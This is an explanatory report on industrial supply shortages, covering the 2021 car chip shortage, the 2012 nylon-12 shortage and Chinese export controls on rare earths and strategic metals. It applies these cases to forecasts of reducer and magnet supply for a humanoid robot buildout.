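Carmakers could not easily switch to phone chips either, because phones often use different types and chips for cars must pass stricter tests. Each controller also needs software written for it, as Toyota's suppliers had found after the 2011 earthquake. Carmakers therefore had to wait for the chips they ordered, which took a year or longer to arrive in 2021 and 2022, up from three to four months before the pandemic.

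### Double ordering

During a shortage, a buyer may ask for more than it needs, or place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel whichever would arrive later. This *double ordering* makes demand look larger than it is.

Suppose a plant makes 80,000 chips a month, and four customers need 25,000 each. The plant fills 80% of every order. Each customer then orders 31,250, hoping to receive 80% of that, or 25,000. Total orders rise to 125,000 and the apparent shortfall grows from 20,000 chips to 45,000, although nobody needs more chips than before. If the plant expands to make 125,000 a month, a fifth of its capacity will stand idle once customers order only what they need.

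Longer waits inflate the order book even when no customer exaggerates its needs. A customer that uses 25,000 chips a month and waits four months for delivery has 100,000 on order. If the wait grows to twelve months, the customer must have 300,000 on order to maintain production. The chip maker's order book would triple with no change in monthly use.

*Improving Supply Chain Coordination by Linking Dynamic Procurement Decision to Multi-Agent System*, a 2010 paper, lists inflated orders during rationing among the causes of the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow larger at each step up the supply chain. According to the Congressional Research Service, chip makers hesitated to expand because the surge in orders might come from customers building stocks. The chip maker Microchip began prioritizing customers who committed to 12 months of orders they could not cancel. Customers could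 previously cancel up to 90 days ahead.

It is unclear how much double ordering took place. The Commerce Department found no evidence of hoarding, investingLive (2022) reported, and stocks of under five days suggest that buyers used chips as they arrived. Buyers could still have placed duplicate orders, because unfilled orders don't add to stocks. By the summer of 2022, some industries faced a possible glut while carmakers were still short of chips, according to Foley.

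### Counting the missing vehicles

The most widely quoted count comes from the consulting firm AutoForecast Solutions, which added up the vehicles that carmakers removed from their production schedules. The firm counted more than 10.5 million in 2021 and nearly 4.4 million in 2022, according to Emkay's *Microchip Shortage* (2023). Other firms used baselines other than these schedules. Allianz's *Missing chips cost EUR100bn to the European auto sector* gives the largest figure because it compares production with 2019.

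| Estimate | Vehicles lost worldwide | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AutoForecast Solutions | 10.5 million in 2021 | Carmakers' production schedules |
| S&P Global Mobility | More than 9.5 million in 2021 | Its own estimate of planned production |
| GlobalData | 7.9 million in 2021 | Its own forecast from early 2021 |
| Allianz | More than 18 million over nearly two years | Production in 2019 |

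A comparison with 2019 also counts vehicles that carmakers didn't build because of lockdowns or weak demand. GlobalData's figure is probably low because its early forecast already allowed for some chip supply problems, though GlobalData assumed that carmakers would make up the lost production within the year.

Even figures from the same firm can differ. The Congressional Research Service uses AutoForecast data to put North America's loss in 2021 at 2.3 million vehicles, while CarEdge's *The Car Chip Shortage Continues* (2022) gives AutoForecast's total for the region as nearly 3.1 million. The lower figure may come from an earlier tally, since The Detroit Bureau reported in mid-2021 that AutoForecast expected the region to lose 2.25 million vehicles in all. It may also leave out plants that slowed down without closing.

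The industry kept producing vehicles throughout the shortage. World output fell from about 88 million light vehicles in 2019 to about 74 million in 2020, mainly because of the pandemic. GlobalData expected output in 2021 to be about 2% higher than in 2020, which would be roughly 14% below 2019. It estimated the loss at about 10% of the vehicles it had forecast. Even in the worst quarter, the 3.5 million vehicles lost were about 16% of average quarterly output in 2019.

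### What carmakers did with too few chips

Carmakers used their scarce chips in their most profitable models. Suppose a small car needs 1,000 chips and earns $1,000 in profit, while a pickup needs 1,500 and earns $8,000. With three million chips, a company can build 3,000 small cars and earn $3 million, or 2,000 pickups and earn $16 million. Motor Finance reports that compact cars' share of lost production was 85% higher than their share of total production, and small cars' share was 46% higher. Some carmakers' profits rose despite lower sales. But favoring profitable models probably reduced the total number of vehicles built, because expensive models tend to use more chips.

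ECG reports that carmakers sold certain models without optional extras to save chips, and some Teslas reached customers without USB ports. This let carmakers deliver cars that would otherwise have waited for a minor part, but probably not many, since a chip from a USB port can't run an engine or an airbag.

Other carmakers built vehicles without the missing parts and parked them. General Motors was holding about 95,000 unfinished vehicles at the end of June 2022, equal to about 16% of its American sales that quarter (GM, 2022). They were mainly large trucks and SUVs (Miller, 2022, *GM Dealer Inventories Increasing, Production Still Constrained*). By the end of September, GM had completed and shipped nearly three quarters of them, or about 70,000. Building them early didn't increase the supply of chips, but it left less assembly to do once the chips arrived, so GM could deliver them sooner.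 Counts of cancelled production didn't include these vehicles while they were waiting for parts.

Tesla went furthest in replacing chips. Tesla's *Q2 2021 Update* (2021) reports that its engineers were developing and testing 19 new versions of its controllers. Utility Dive reports that writing the new software took weeks. Tesla built a record 206,421 vehicles in the second quarter, 14% more than in the previous quarter. It could change its controllers quickly partly because it designs many of its components itself, whereas a carmaker that buys finished controllers has to wait for its supplier to redesign them.

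Even with substitution, chip supply still limited Tesla's output. Elon Musk called it "fundamentally the governing factor on our output", Fortune (2021) reported, and Tesla gave cars priority over home batteries when allocating chips. It produced the Model 3 and Model Y at about 86% of installed capacity, though factory upgrades explain part of the gap. In October, Tesla (2021) still listed chip shortages among the reasons its factories couldn't run at full speed.

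### Working out when a shortage will end

A forecaster can estimate a shortage's length from four things: the queue, the production time, the qualification time, and whether anyone has a reason to invest. The first three give the wait for a part:

wait from an approved supplier = queue + production time

wait from a new supplier = qualification time + queue + production time

A buyer's time in the queue is the number of parts on order ahead of it divided by the plant's monthly output. If 900,000 chips are on order ahead and the plant makes 90,000 a month, the buyer queues for ten months. If making the chip then takes two months, as it did at Naka in 2011, the total wait is a year, which matches what carmakers faced in 2021. If a third of the orders ahead are duplicates that customers later cancel, the time in the queue falls to under seven months.

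When chip plants are full, a carmaker that gets its chips sooner takes them from another buyer, so the overall shortage continues. It ends only when total output rises enough or other customers buy less, so the forecaster has to estimate when either could happen.

Here are the possible routes in this case. The six months for testing is an assumption. Tesla needed only weeks for some chips, and other companies may have needed more than a year.

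| Route | Start | Time needed | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the same chip | December 2020 | 10 months in the queue and 2 in production | December 2021 |
| Switch to another existing chip | December 2020 | 6 months of testing, then the same 12-month wait | June 2022 |
| Use capacity that electronics makers no longer need | Mid-2022 | 6 months of testing and 2 in production | Early 2023 |
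| Build a new plant | December 2021 | 2 to 3 years | December 2023 to December 2024 |

The first two routes could help individual carmakers but not the whole industry. New plants came too late. In December 2021, TSMC founded a company to build a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, that makes chips for cars and other products. The company, now partly owned by Toyota and Denso, began production in December 2024, about a year and a half after the shortage had eased.

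In July 2023 S&P Global Mobility judged that chips no longer limited car production. Demand for phones and computers had cooled, and some chip makers had moved capacity to cars. Carmakers had also adapted their schedules to the supply they could get. There were still too few plants for older chips.

A forecaster in December 2020 could have known that chip plants were nearly full and that new ones would take at least two years, though not that electronics demand would weaken in 2022. It would have been reasonable to predict that the shortage would last until 2023 or later unless electronics makers bought fewer chips, but the published forecasts were much more optimistic.

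| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected end | Months until mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Bosch and Continental | Six to nine months later | 30 |
| Early 2021 | IHS Markit | Third quarter of 2021 | About 28 |
| August 2021 | IHS Markit | First or second quarter of 2022 | 22 |
| January 2022 | S&P Global Platts | Early 2023 | 17 |

For more than a year, forecasters kept predicting that the shortage would end in about six months to a year. That is roughly how long a chip order takes to arrive when a plant has spare capacity, but these plants were full. Forecasters also underestimated the lost production. AutoForecast first projected 767,700 lost vehicles for 2022, less than a fifth of its final count. More pessimistic forecasts were somewhat better on timing. The Boston Consulting Group expected the shortfall in car production to last into 2024, according to S&P Global.

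*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the 2021 shortage to argue that chip capacity takes years to expand. The paper treats car chips as an easy case because cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips and don't need the most advanced ones. But carmakers had trouble getting chips in large part because they were small customers buying a cheap product. Buyers of advanced AI chips pay far more, so chip makers have a much stronger reason to add capacity for them, even though the plants are harder to build.

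Reducer makers would have a stronger reason to expand than car chip makers had, because humanoid robots could become their largest market. They would still have to judge whether the orders reflected real demand. If five robot companies each expect to win 40% of the market and order reducers to match, they will order twice as many as the market needs. Non-cancellable orders are therefore better evidence of future capacity than announced robot production targets.

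Suppliers' hesitation to build new capacity could alone rule out the forecast of ten million humanoids a year. A year passed between the first warnings about car chips and the founding of the company behind the Kumamoto plant. The forecast allows only about two years of full-speed production after the surge in demand. If reducer makers spent one of those years deciding whether to build, robot output would have to double about every two months in the remaining year.

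## Judging whether something else will do: the 2012 nylon-12 shortage

In 2012, an explosion cut off about half the world's supply of a raw material for nylon-12, a plastic used in fuel and brake lines, and the damaged plant took eight months to restart. There is no record of a car factory stopping, largely because other plastics could do the job and carmakers agreed to approve them quickly. The loss had looked as serious as the 2021 chip shortage, when carmakers mostly had to wait because few other chips would work in their controllers.

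### From butadiene to brake lines

On 31 March 2012, a tank of butadiene, a highly flammable chemical, exploded at Evonik's complex in Marl, Germany. The explosion and fire killed two workers and severely damaged the plant that made cyclododecatriene, or CDT. About 130 firefighters took 15 hours to put out the fire, according to Inbound Logistics (2023).

```
Butadiene ── CDT ── Laurolactam ── Nylon-12 ── Fuel and brake lines
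```

Chemists make CDT, a ring of twelve carbon atoms, by joining three butadiene molecules. Further steps turn CDT into laurolactam, and linking laurolactam molecules into long chains gives nylon-12, a tough plastic also called polyamide 12 or PA-12. Other companies shape the plastic into tubes and connectors or use it to coat metal pipes. For a carmaker, the tubing company was typically in tier 1, the nylon maker in tier 2 and the CDT plant in tier 3.

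Only four companies made nylon-12: Evonik, Arkema, EMS-Grivory and Ube. Plastics Technology's *Flurry of Industry Activity Aims to Bridge Nylon 12 Shortage* reports that only Evonik made its own CDT. The other three bought theirs from Evonik, BASF or Invista, so a carmaker that bought nylon-12 from one of them could still depend on Evonik's plant in Marl.

Estimates of Evonik's share differ. Gardner Business Media's *Output at Damaged Resin Plant Won’t Resume for 6 Months* reports that Evonik's CDT went into about half the world's nylon-12, and that Evonik made about 25% of the nylon. If both figures are right, about a third of its rivals' output relied on Evonik's CDT. Canadian Plastics' *PA-12 resin shortage won’t impact auto industry* gives a similar share for the nylon but about 70% for CDT, perhaps because it counts only the CDT that nylon makers bought from others. HuffPost reported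 that the explosion had cut off about 40% of the world's nylon-12, which may include nylon that Evonik's rivals could no longer make. None of these reports gives a share for laurolactam.

Arkema soon ran short, and on 10 April it declared force majeure in Europe, meaning that events beyond its control excused it from its delivery contracts. Arkema and Evonik together had about half the world's capacity to make nylon-12, according to an IHS analysis published by AI Online. The other producers could not fill the gap because they were already running at or near full capacity, as Gardner Business Media's *Suppliers, Carmakers to Meet on Resin Crisis* reported.

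TI Automotive, a large maker of fuel and brake lines, wrote to its customers on 12 April that the shortage was "real and immediate". It warned of a high risk that some customers' factories would have to interrupt production within weeks, according to Automotive World's *Resin crisis exposes supply chain fragility*.

### One set of tests for everyone

On 17 April about 200 people from eight carmakers and 50 suppliers met in Troy, near Detroit. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a non-profit trade body, ran the meeting. According to Sheffi (2023), a supply chain researcher at MIT, the attendees formed six committees, whose tasks included managing the remaining stocks, raising output at existing suppliers and finding replacement materials.

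It was easier to find a replacement than to get it approved. A fuel system has to keep polluting vapours in, so a bad substitute could break emissions rules as well as leak. An official of a suppliers' association told Reuters that using untested plastics would risk legal and warranty costs, according to CHEManager's *Key Maker of Auto Resin May Be Out until Winter* (2012). Even interim approval of a new material usually took eight weeks or longer, and carmakers had different procedures. A supplier offering four plastics to eight carmakers might have needed 32 sets of tests, instead of the four it would need if they all accepted the same tests.

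AIAG (2012) announced that by 23 April a shorter shared test plan had the support of Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Hyundai-Kia, Volkswagen, Harley-Davidson and the truck maker PACCAR. The companies approved the final version for connectors and multi-layer tubing on 30 April, and AIAG published it for free. They were still working on a plan for coatings on metal tubes, which they expected to finish in mid-May.

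The new process was meant to take three to four weeks, so a supplier that started on 1 May could have had approval between 22 and 29 May, compared with 26 June at the earliest under the old process. The Detroit Bureau reported that GM's chief executive believed the company could manage without new sources until at least the end of May. The shorter tests may therefore have prevented a stoppage of several weeks at GM, though its stocks might have lasted longer. Approved plastic still had to go through the tubing factories before it could reach a car.

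### How close the substitutes were

A fuel line has to withstand gasoline and, in some cars, fuel that is mostly alcohol. It also has to stay flexible in freezing weather and absorb little moisture, because nylon swells and softens when it takes up water.

A nylon's name roughly indicates how well it will do this. Nylon molecules are long chains in which stretches of carbon atoms alternate with *amide groups*, small clusters of atoms that attract water. A nylon with longer carbon stretches has fewer amide groups, so it absorbs less water and is usually more flexible in the cold. The numbers in the name show how many carbon atoms are in each block of the chain. Nylon-12 has one repeating block of twelve, while nylon 610 alternates blocks of six and ten, for an average of eight.

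| Nylon | Carbon atoms per amide group |
|---|---|
| 6 (a common general-purpose nylon) | 6 |
| 610 | 8 |
| 612 | 9 |
| 1010 | 10 |
| 1012 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 |

By this measure nylon 1012 is the closest to nylon-12, and all four substitutes are closer than nylon 6. IHS Markit (2013) notes that nylons 11 and 12 resist humidity better and have better mechanical and thermal properties. The carbon count is only a first guide, because additives and tube design also affect performance.

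Three weeks after the explosion, Evonik was offering its customers all four substitutes. It said their properties were comparable to those of nylon-12 and that none of them needed CDT, according to *Fire at the CDT plant*. DuPont recommended nylons 610, 612 and 1010, and Rhodia advertised its nylon 610 as a "true drop-in solution" for tubing. Carmakers had good reason to insist on tests, since all three companies were selling the substitutes they promoted.

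A buyer also had to check what each substitute was made from. Nylons 612 and 1012 contain a twelve-carbon acid that some producers make from CDT and others by fermentation. A carmaker that switched to another company's nylon 612 without asking about the acid could still have depended on CDT. The ten-carbon acid in nylons 610 and 1010 usually comes from castor oil, which avoids CDT but creates a different shared source, since India grows most of the world's castor beans.

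### Eight months without the plant

Evonik first said that repairs would take at least three months and might last until winter. IHS expected six to eight months, which was about right. Evonik began rebuilding in June, received its operating permit in November and restarted the plant in December. It planned to ship the first nylon-12 made from the new CDT in January 2013, according to *Operating permit for CDT plant in Marl*. In early February the plant passed a 72-hour test at full capacity, and by the end of the month Evonik had lifted its force majeure, as *Evonik producing CDT and polyamide 12 without any limitations* (2013) reports.

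Car production seems to have continued throughout. No carmaker had reported a cut by 18 April, and about a week later Ford's finance chief expected to get through the shortage "without any issues". Later that spring an AIAG official told Just Auto that carmakers and their suppliers were already using many alternatives, some more expensive. Sheffi writes that carmakers kept building cars even though the plant was closed until December. He gives no production figures, so a short stoppage may have gone unnoticed, but a loss on the scale of 2011 or 2021 would have been noticed.

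Evonik's *Annual Report 2012* describes a "massive shortage" of nylon-12 products and a significant drop in the company's sales volume. Analysts put the world market at about 100,000 tons a year, so losing half of it for eight months would have meant a shortfall of about 33,000 tons.

Several things helped fill the gap, but nobody seems to have published how many tons each contributed. Evonik bought raw materials from other companies. Invista, which also made carpets, gave up its contractual claims on some CDT capacity so that more could go to the car industry. Japanese suppliers had nylon-12 producers at home and probably some stocks. Other industries may have gone short. Makers of solar panels, ski boots and offshore pipelines also used nylon-12, and AIAG's official thought many of them had coordinated their response less than carmakers had.

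Carmakers were also lucky that nylon-12 had been scarce before the explosion. Demand from solar panel makers had pushed up its price over the previous two years, so tubing companies were already looking for alternatives. According to the IHS analysis, they had tested and specified nylons 610 or 1010 for some fuel-system parts before the plant blew up. Without this head start, three or four weeks might not have been enough to find and test a suitable plastic. An earlier scare had similarly prepared chip makers for the loss of Ukrainian neon.

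Replacing nylon-12 in a car took weeks or months, but adding a new source took years. Plastics Technology's *Nylon 12 Gains New Fully-Integrated Producer* reports that Invista planned to become the first new producer in over 30 years to make both the nylon and its raw materials. It expected customers' qualification tests to begin in 2015 at the earliest. By 2014 Evonik was developing a way to make nylon-12 without CDT, according to *Evonik Lifts Capacity for PA 12 at Marl* (Willams, 2014).

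### Why the pessimists were wrong

In April 2012 Michael Robinet, an analyst at IHS, doubted that carmakers would find a replacement quickly. He argued that if suitable materials existed, they would already be widely used (PlasticsToday, 2012).

But a substitute can go unused for years and still be good enough in an emergency, because a shortage changes the company's options. Suppose a car needs two kilograms of nylon-12 and a substitute costs €5 more per kilogram. In a normal year, a company that builds a million cars has no reason to spend an extra €10 million and run a new set of tests. When the nylon-12 runs out, the company must choose between paying €10 more per car and losing the sale of a €20,000 car.

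A substitute can also help if it replaces the scarce material in only some of its uses. Suppose one of the car's two kilograms of nylon-12 is in plastic tubing and the other is in coatings on metal tubes, and the supply falls by half. If the substitute works only in the tubing, the company can use all its remaining nylon-12 for the coatings and build as many cars as before.

### Questions to ask about a substitute

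The answers to five questions explain much of the difference between the nylon shortage and the 2021 chip shortage. A forecaster can ask the same questions about any part.

| Question | Nylon-12 in 2012 | Car microcontrollers in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a near-equivalent? | Yes, several other nylons | Sometimes, but it needs new software |
| Does it avoid the input that is short? | Yes, if its maker doesn't use CDT | Usually not, because other chips needed the same full plants |
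| Can anyone make enough of it? | Apparently yes, with help from stocks and other CDT makers | No, because the plants were nearly full |
| Who has to approve it? | Carmakers and their tubing suppliers | Carmakers and the makers of each controller |
| Can they share the tests? | Yes | Only partly, because controllers and their software differ |

The first three questions decide whether a substitute can fill the gap at all, and the last two mostly affect how soon.

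Reducers look hard to replace, more like the chips than the nylon. Engineers design a robot joint around the size, weight and gear ratio of a particular reducer. A simpler gearbox may be heavier, or may have more play between its teeth, which makes the hand at the end of the arm less precise. Using one can mean redesigning the joint and adjusting the software that controls it.

Robot makers would also find it harder to share tests, because their joints differ more than fuel lines do. Some tests are slow, too. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, testing a new gearbox for that long takes almost 14 months, even if it runs day and night. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads, but they have to judge how well the result predicts normal wear. A robot maker that waits for a shortage before testing another gearbox could lose a year or more of a three-year buildout.

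## Allowing for deliberate cut-offs: China's export controls

Evonik, its customers and even some other chemical companies worked to replace the plastic lost after the explosion at Marl. But a government that cuts off a supply on purpose may want the shortage to last. China has several times restricted exports of metals used in chips and magnets, and in 2025 its export licensing delayed magnets for Tesla's Optimus robot.

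### How a cut-off differs from a fire

Suppose the sharpener firm buys its gears abroad, and the exporting country stops shipments during a dispute over tariffs. The gear factory is undamaged and could deliver tomorrow, so the time to recover depends on when the two governments reach a deal, which might take two weeks or several years.

The exporting government can also choose which buyers to cut off. A fire at the gear factory would affect the sharpener firm and all its rivals. But if the government cuts off only that firm, the rivals can make the missing sharpeners, and world output may hardly fall.

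Under a licence requirement, officials approve sales case by case, so they can allow a factory enough gears to keep running but not enough to build a stock. Licences are particularly awkward for a fast-growing industry. Suppose a robot maker's output doubles every six and a half months and a licence takes six months. If the company applies for the number of magnets it uses today, the shipment will cover only about half its needs when it arrives. It could apply for more, but officials may suspect it of stockpiling.

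Stopping exports may cost the exporting country very little. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) reports that China exported $82 million worth of rare earths in October, compared with $39.6 billion worth of chips. The rare-earth figure, which excludes finished magnets, was about 0.02% of China's exports that month.

### From ore to magnet

```
Ore ── Concentrate ── Separated oxides ── Metals and alloys ── Magnets ── Motors
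```

The motors in a humanoid's joints typically use strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the *rare earths*, 17 metals with similar chemistry that usually occur together in the same ore. Many of these magnets also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths that help a magnet keep its strength when the motor gets hot.

The chokepoint is usually a later step than mining. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that American mines produced concentrate containing 51,000 tons of rare-earth oxides in 2025, worth $240 million. The United States still imported rare-earth compounds and metals, because it can mine much more ore than it can process.

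Separating the metals is difficult because they behave almost identically. A refinery dissolves the concentrate and stirs the liquid with a solvent that picks up slightly more of one metal than of another. If each step raises the ratio between two metals by half, turning an equal mixture into one that is 99.9% pure takes 17 perfect steps. Real refineries can use hundreds of tanks, because no step is perfect and the ore contains many metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makes about 90% of the magnets.

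A new mine may also contain the wrong rare earths. The ore at Mountain Pass in California, the main American mine, has plenty of neodymium but very little dysprosium or terbium.

Import figures aren't enough to identify a chokepoint either. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists 16 minerals for which the United States relied entirely on imports in 2025. They include gallium, but also asbestos, which few American manufacturers need.

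### The controls since 2010

| Date | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Rare-earth shipments to Japan stalled during a dispute | Shipments resumed after about two months |
| August 2023 | China required licences for exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
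| April 2025 | China required licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | China added five rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The 2010 dispute began when Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships. China denied ordering an embargo, and it is still unclear how much of the delay was deliberate. The later controls were official and public.

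The October 2025 rules went furthest, covering some foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026). A German company could have needed China's permission to sell a German-made magnet to an American customer. China suspended the rules for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea.

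On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, a day before it was due to expire, while negotiating a longer trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 24 November it did the same for controls on gallium, germanium and antimony (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). By then, Trump and Xi had met three times that year and planned to meet again at a G20 summit (The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026). Two months is too short for a magnet buyer to qualify another supplier, let alone for anyone to build a refinery.

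### Magnet exports and idle car plants in 2025

Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tons in May 2025, from roughly 600 tons a month in 2024. Ford closed its Chicago Explorer plant for a week that month. In Japan, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift on 26 May and returned to full production in mid-June. Several European parts makers also halted production lines.

These stoppages were short considering that shipments to the United States had fallen by more than 90%. Existing stocks of magnets and finished motors must have carried most factories through until China approved more licences. By August 2025, monthly shipments were back to about 590 tons. If China had kept shipments that low for a year, few factories would have had enough stock.

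The recovery was uneven. China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but exports to the United States remained restricted (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). In August, shipments to the United States fell 20% from July, to 512 tons (MiningMX, 2026, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*). The consultancy Capital Economics thought China was testing the truce by approving licences more slowly, but one month's fall could also have other causes, such as weaker orders.

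China also restricted magnet exports to Japan from January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister commented on Taiwan. In February it put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for exports with possible military uses. By August magnet shipments to Japan were 17% lower than a year earlier, but shipments to Germany had fallen by 22%, so the drop in Japan is weak evidence that the measures reduced shipments.

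### The Nexperia dispute

A government can also hold back a cheap finished part. Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost only a few cents. It makes its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its shipments used to come from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packaged and tested the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

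In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia because it feared that technology would go to Wingtech. China then banned exports of Nexperia's products (Reuters, *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*, 2025). On 29 October Europe's carmakers warned that they might have to halt production within days (TTNews, 2025).

| Company | Reported effect |
|---|---|
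| Honda | Stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada |
| Nissan | Cut output at one Japanese plant by about 900 vehicles, then planned to cut another 1,400 |
| Bosch | Had to interrupt production at three factories in Germany and Portugal |
| Volkswagen | Avoided shutdowns by buying from another supplier |
| Toyota | Unaffected in early November |

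The table draws on several reports, including Chiang's *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers*, Chiang and Hsiao's *Nexperia chip disruption forces Honda and Nissan to cut production*, and Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*.

Honda, which suffered most, built 53,646 vehicles in North America in November 2025, 61% fewer than a year earlier. According to the trade publication SemiMedia, it expected the chip shortage to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its profit by 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) reports that Honda cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles because of both the shortage and weak demand in Asia.

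China lifted its restrictions on civilian chips on 9 November, about two weeks after Honda's first cuts. Honda aimed to return to normal production by 24 November, helped by alternative parts (Reuters' *Honda Resumes Normal N. America Production*, 2025). Many carmakers had increased their chip stocks after the 2021 shortage, but some evidently had only a few weeks' supply of these chips.

Nexperia itself took much longer to recover, because the dispute split it in two. The Dutch side lost access to the packaging plants in China, while the Chinese side lost access to the European wafers. Nexperia China began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and started early production with them in July and August 2026. The Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It was also suing Wingtech and others for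 damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" and the car industry was suffering "quite heavily". He blamed competitors for moving capacity away from basic chips, and said AI data centres and robotics were taking up capacity (Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). A robot buildout would add to demand for the same cheap components, so a second cut-off could hit an industry that already had no spare supply.

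### The estimated cost of losing gallium and germanium

Gallium goes into chips for mobile phones and electric cars, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Two weeks before China banned sales of both to the United States, the US Geological Survey published *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimates, in three steps, what a complete halt to China's exports of the two metals would cost the American economy.

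They first counted the lost supply as China's net exports of gallium, which were 159 tons in 2022, out of a world output of 638 tons. They then subtracted what companies elsewhere could release from their stocks.

Then they estimated how prices would respond. A 1% rise in the price of gallium reduces the amount that buyers want by about 0.53% and increases other producers' output by about 0.40%, as long as those producers have spare capacity. The market balances when the price is about 2.6 times its old level, which leaves

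gallium outside China = 2.6^(−0.53) ≈ 60% of the original amount

Finally, the researchers used an input-output table of purchases among 405 American industries. A computer searched for the pattern of production that would use no more gallium than was available and stay closest to the original. Only some chips contain gallium, so the researchers estimated what share of each industry's output needs it. If a tenth of an industry's products use gallium, losing all gallium directly stops only that tenth.

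| Chinese exports stopped for a year | Price rise | Fall in supply outside China | Loss to the US economy (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Over 150% | 39.5% | $3.1 billion ($1.7 to $8.2 billion) |
| Germanium | 26% | 5.5% | $0.4 billion ($0.01 to $1.1 billion) |
| Both | As above | As above | $3.4 billion ($1.7 to $9.0 billion) |

Cutting off germanium does less damage, mainly because producers outside China have more stocks and spare capacity. Stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's exports for the year.

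The estimated $3.1 billion gallium loss is 23 times the value of American gallium imports in 2025, which Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts at about $15 million of gallium metal and $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers. Under Hulten's rule, losing 39.5% of these imports would cause a loss of only about $50 million. Higher prices account for just 6% of the estimated loss, and the rest comes from lower production. The total loss is still only 0.013% of American output in 2021.

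The model may overstate the loss because customers in it can't switch between products, such as wireless equipment and fibre-optic cable. It may also understate the loss because it leaves out foreign-made devices that contain the metals and might become unavailable. The actual ban applied only to sales to the United States, whereas the model assumed that China had stopped exporting to everyone, so the ban didn't test the estimate.

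### Getting round a control

Small quantities are easy to reroute. USGS (2026), the Geological Survey's annual summary for germanium, reports that American imports of the metal fell by 67% to 7 tons in 2025 because of the ban. The 2024 total was therefore about 21 tons, roughly one heavy truckload. Imports of germanium dioxide rose by about 6 tons, but the Survey thinks buyers were probably trying to get ahead of tariffs on Canadian goods. After the ban, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and some of it had probably come from China.

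Magnets are harder to divert, because each motor needs a particular shape and the exporter has to tell Chinese officials who will use the magnets. A robot maker can avoid the controls by buying complete motors in China, since the April 2025 licence requirements cover magnets but not finished motors. This keeps its production line running but makes it even more dependent on China, which could extend the controls to motors.

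Stockpiles help only if they hold the right material. The American defence stockpile held germanium but no gallium, according to a 2023 report cited by the United Nations University (UNU). A country without magnet factories also can't use a stock of rare-earth oxide.

New refineries and magnet plants would reduce the dependence, but in September 2026 analysts still thought Western alternatives were years from having much effect, MiningMX reports. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, planned to start by making about 1,000 tons of magnets a year at its first factory in Texas. The United States imported half that much from China in August 2026 alone. In 2025 MP announced a second factory that would bring its total to 10,000 tons a year, but it didn't expect to start commissioning the plant until 2028.

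Investors hesitate partly because China can end a shortage at any time. Rare-earth prices rose sharply after the 2010 dispute, and Molycorp spent heavily to reopen the Mountain Pass mine. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. In 2025 the American government guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for its neodymium and praseodymium to reduce this risk.

A plant for gallium and germanium could be much cheaper. Nassar and colleagues mention a proposed $150 million project at a zinc smelter in Tennessee that could supply up to 80% of American needs. The project would cost far less than a possible loss of $3.4 billion a year, but, as with cheap car chips, most of the benefit of avoiding a shortage would go to the buyers, not the smelter's owner. Kumar's study of the Chinese controls argues that China cannot count a price rise as a success if it also brings new producers into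 the market. The gallium controls could still fail by that standard, but probably too late to help a robot maker in the first years of a buildout.

Motor designers can also use less of the controlled metals, or none.

| Alternative | Does it avoid the April 2025 licences? | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium | Yes | Loses strength sooner in a hot motor |
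| Samarium-cobalt magnet | No, samarium also needs a licence | Withstands heat, but is weaker and more brittle |
| Ferrite (iron-based ceramic) magnet | Yes | About a third of the magnetic field, so the motor must be larger |
| Motor without permanent magnets | Yes | Usually heavier, and uses extra current to create its field |

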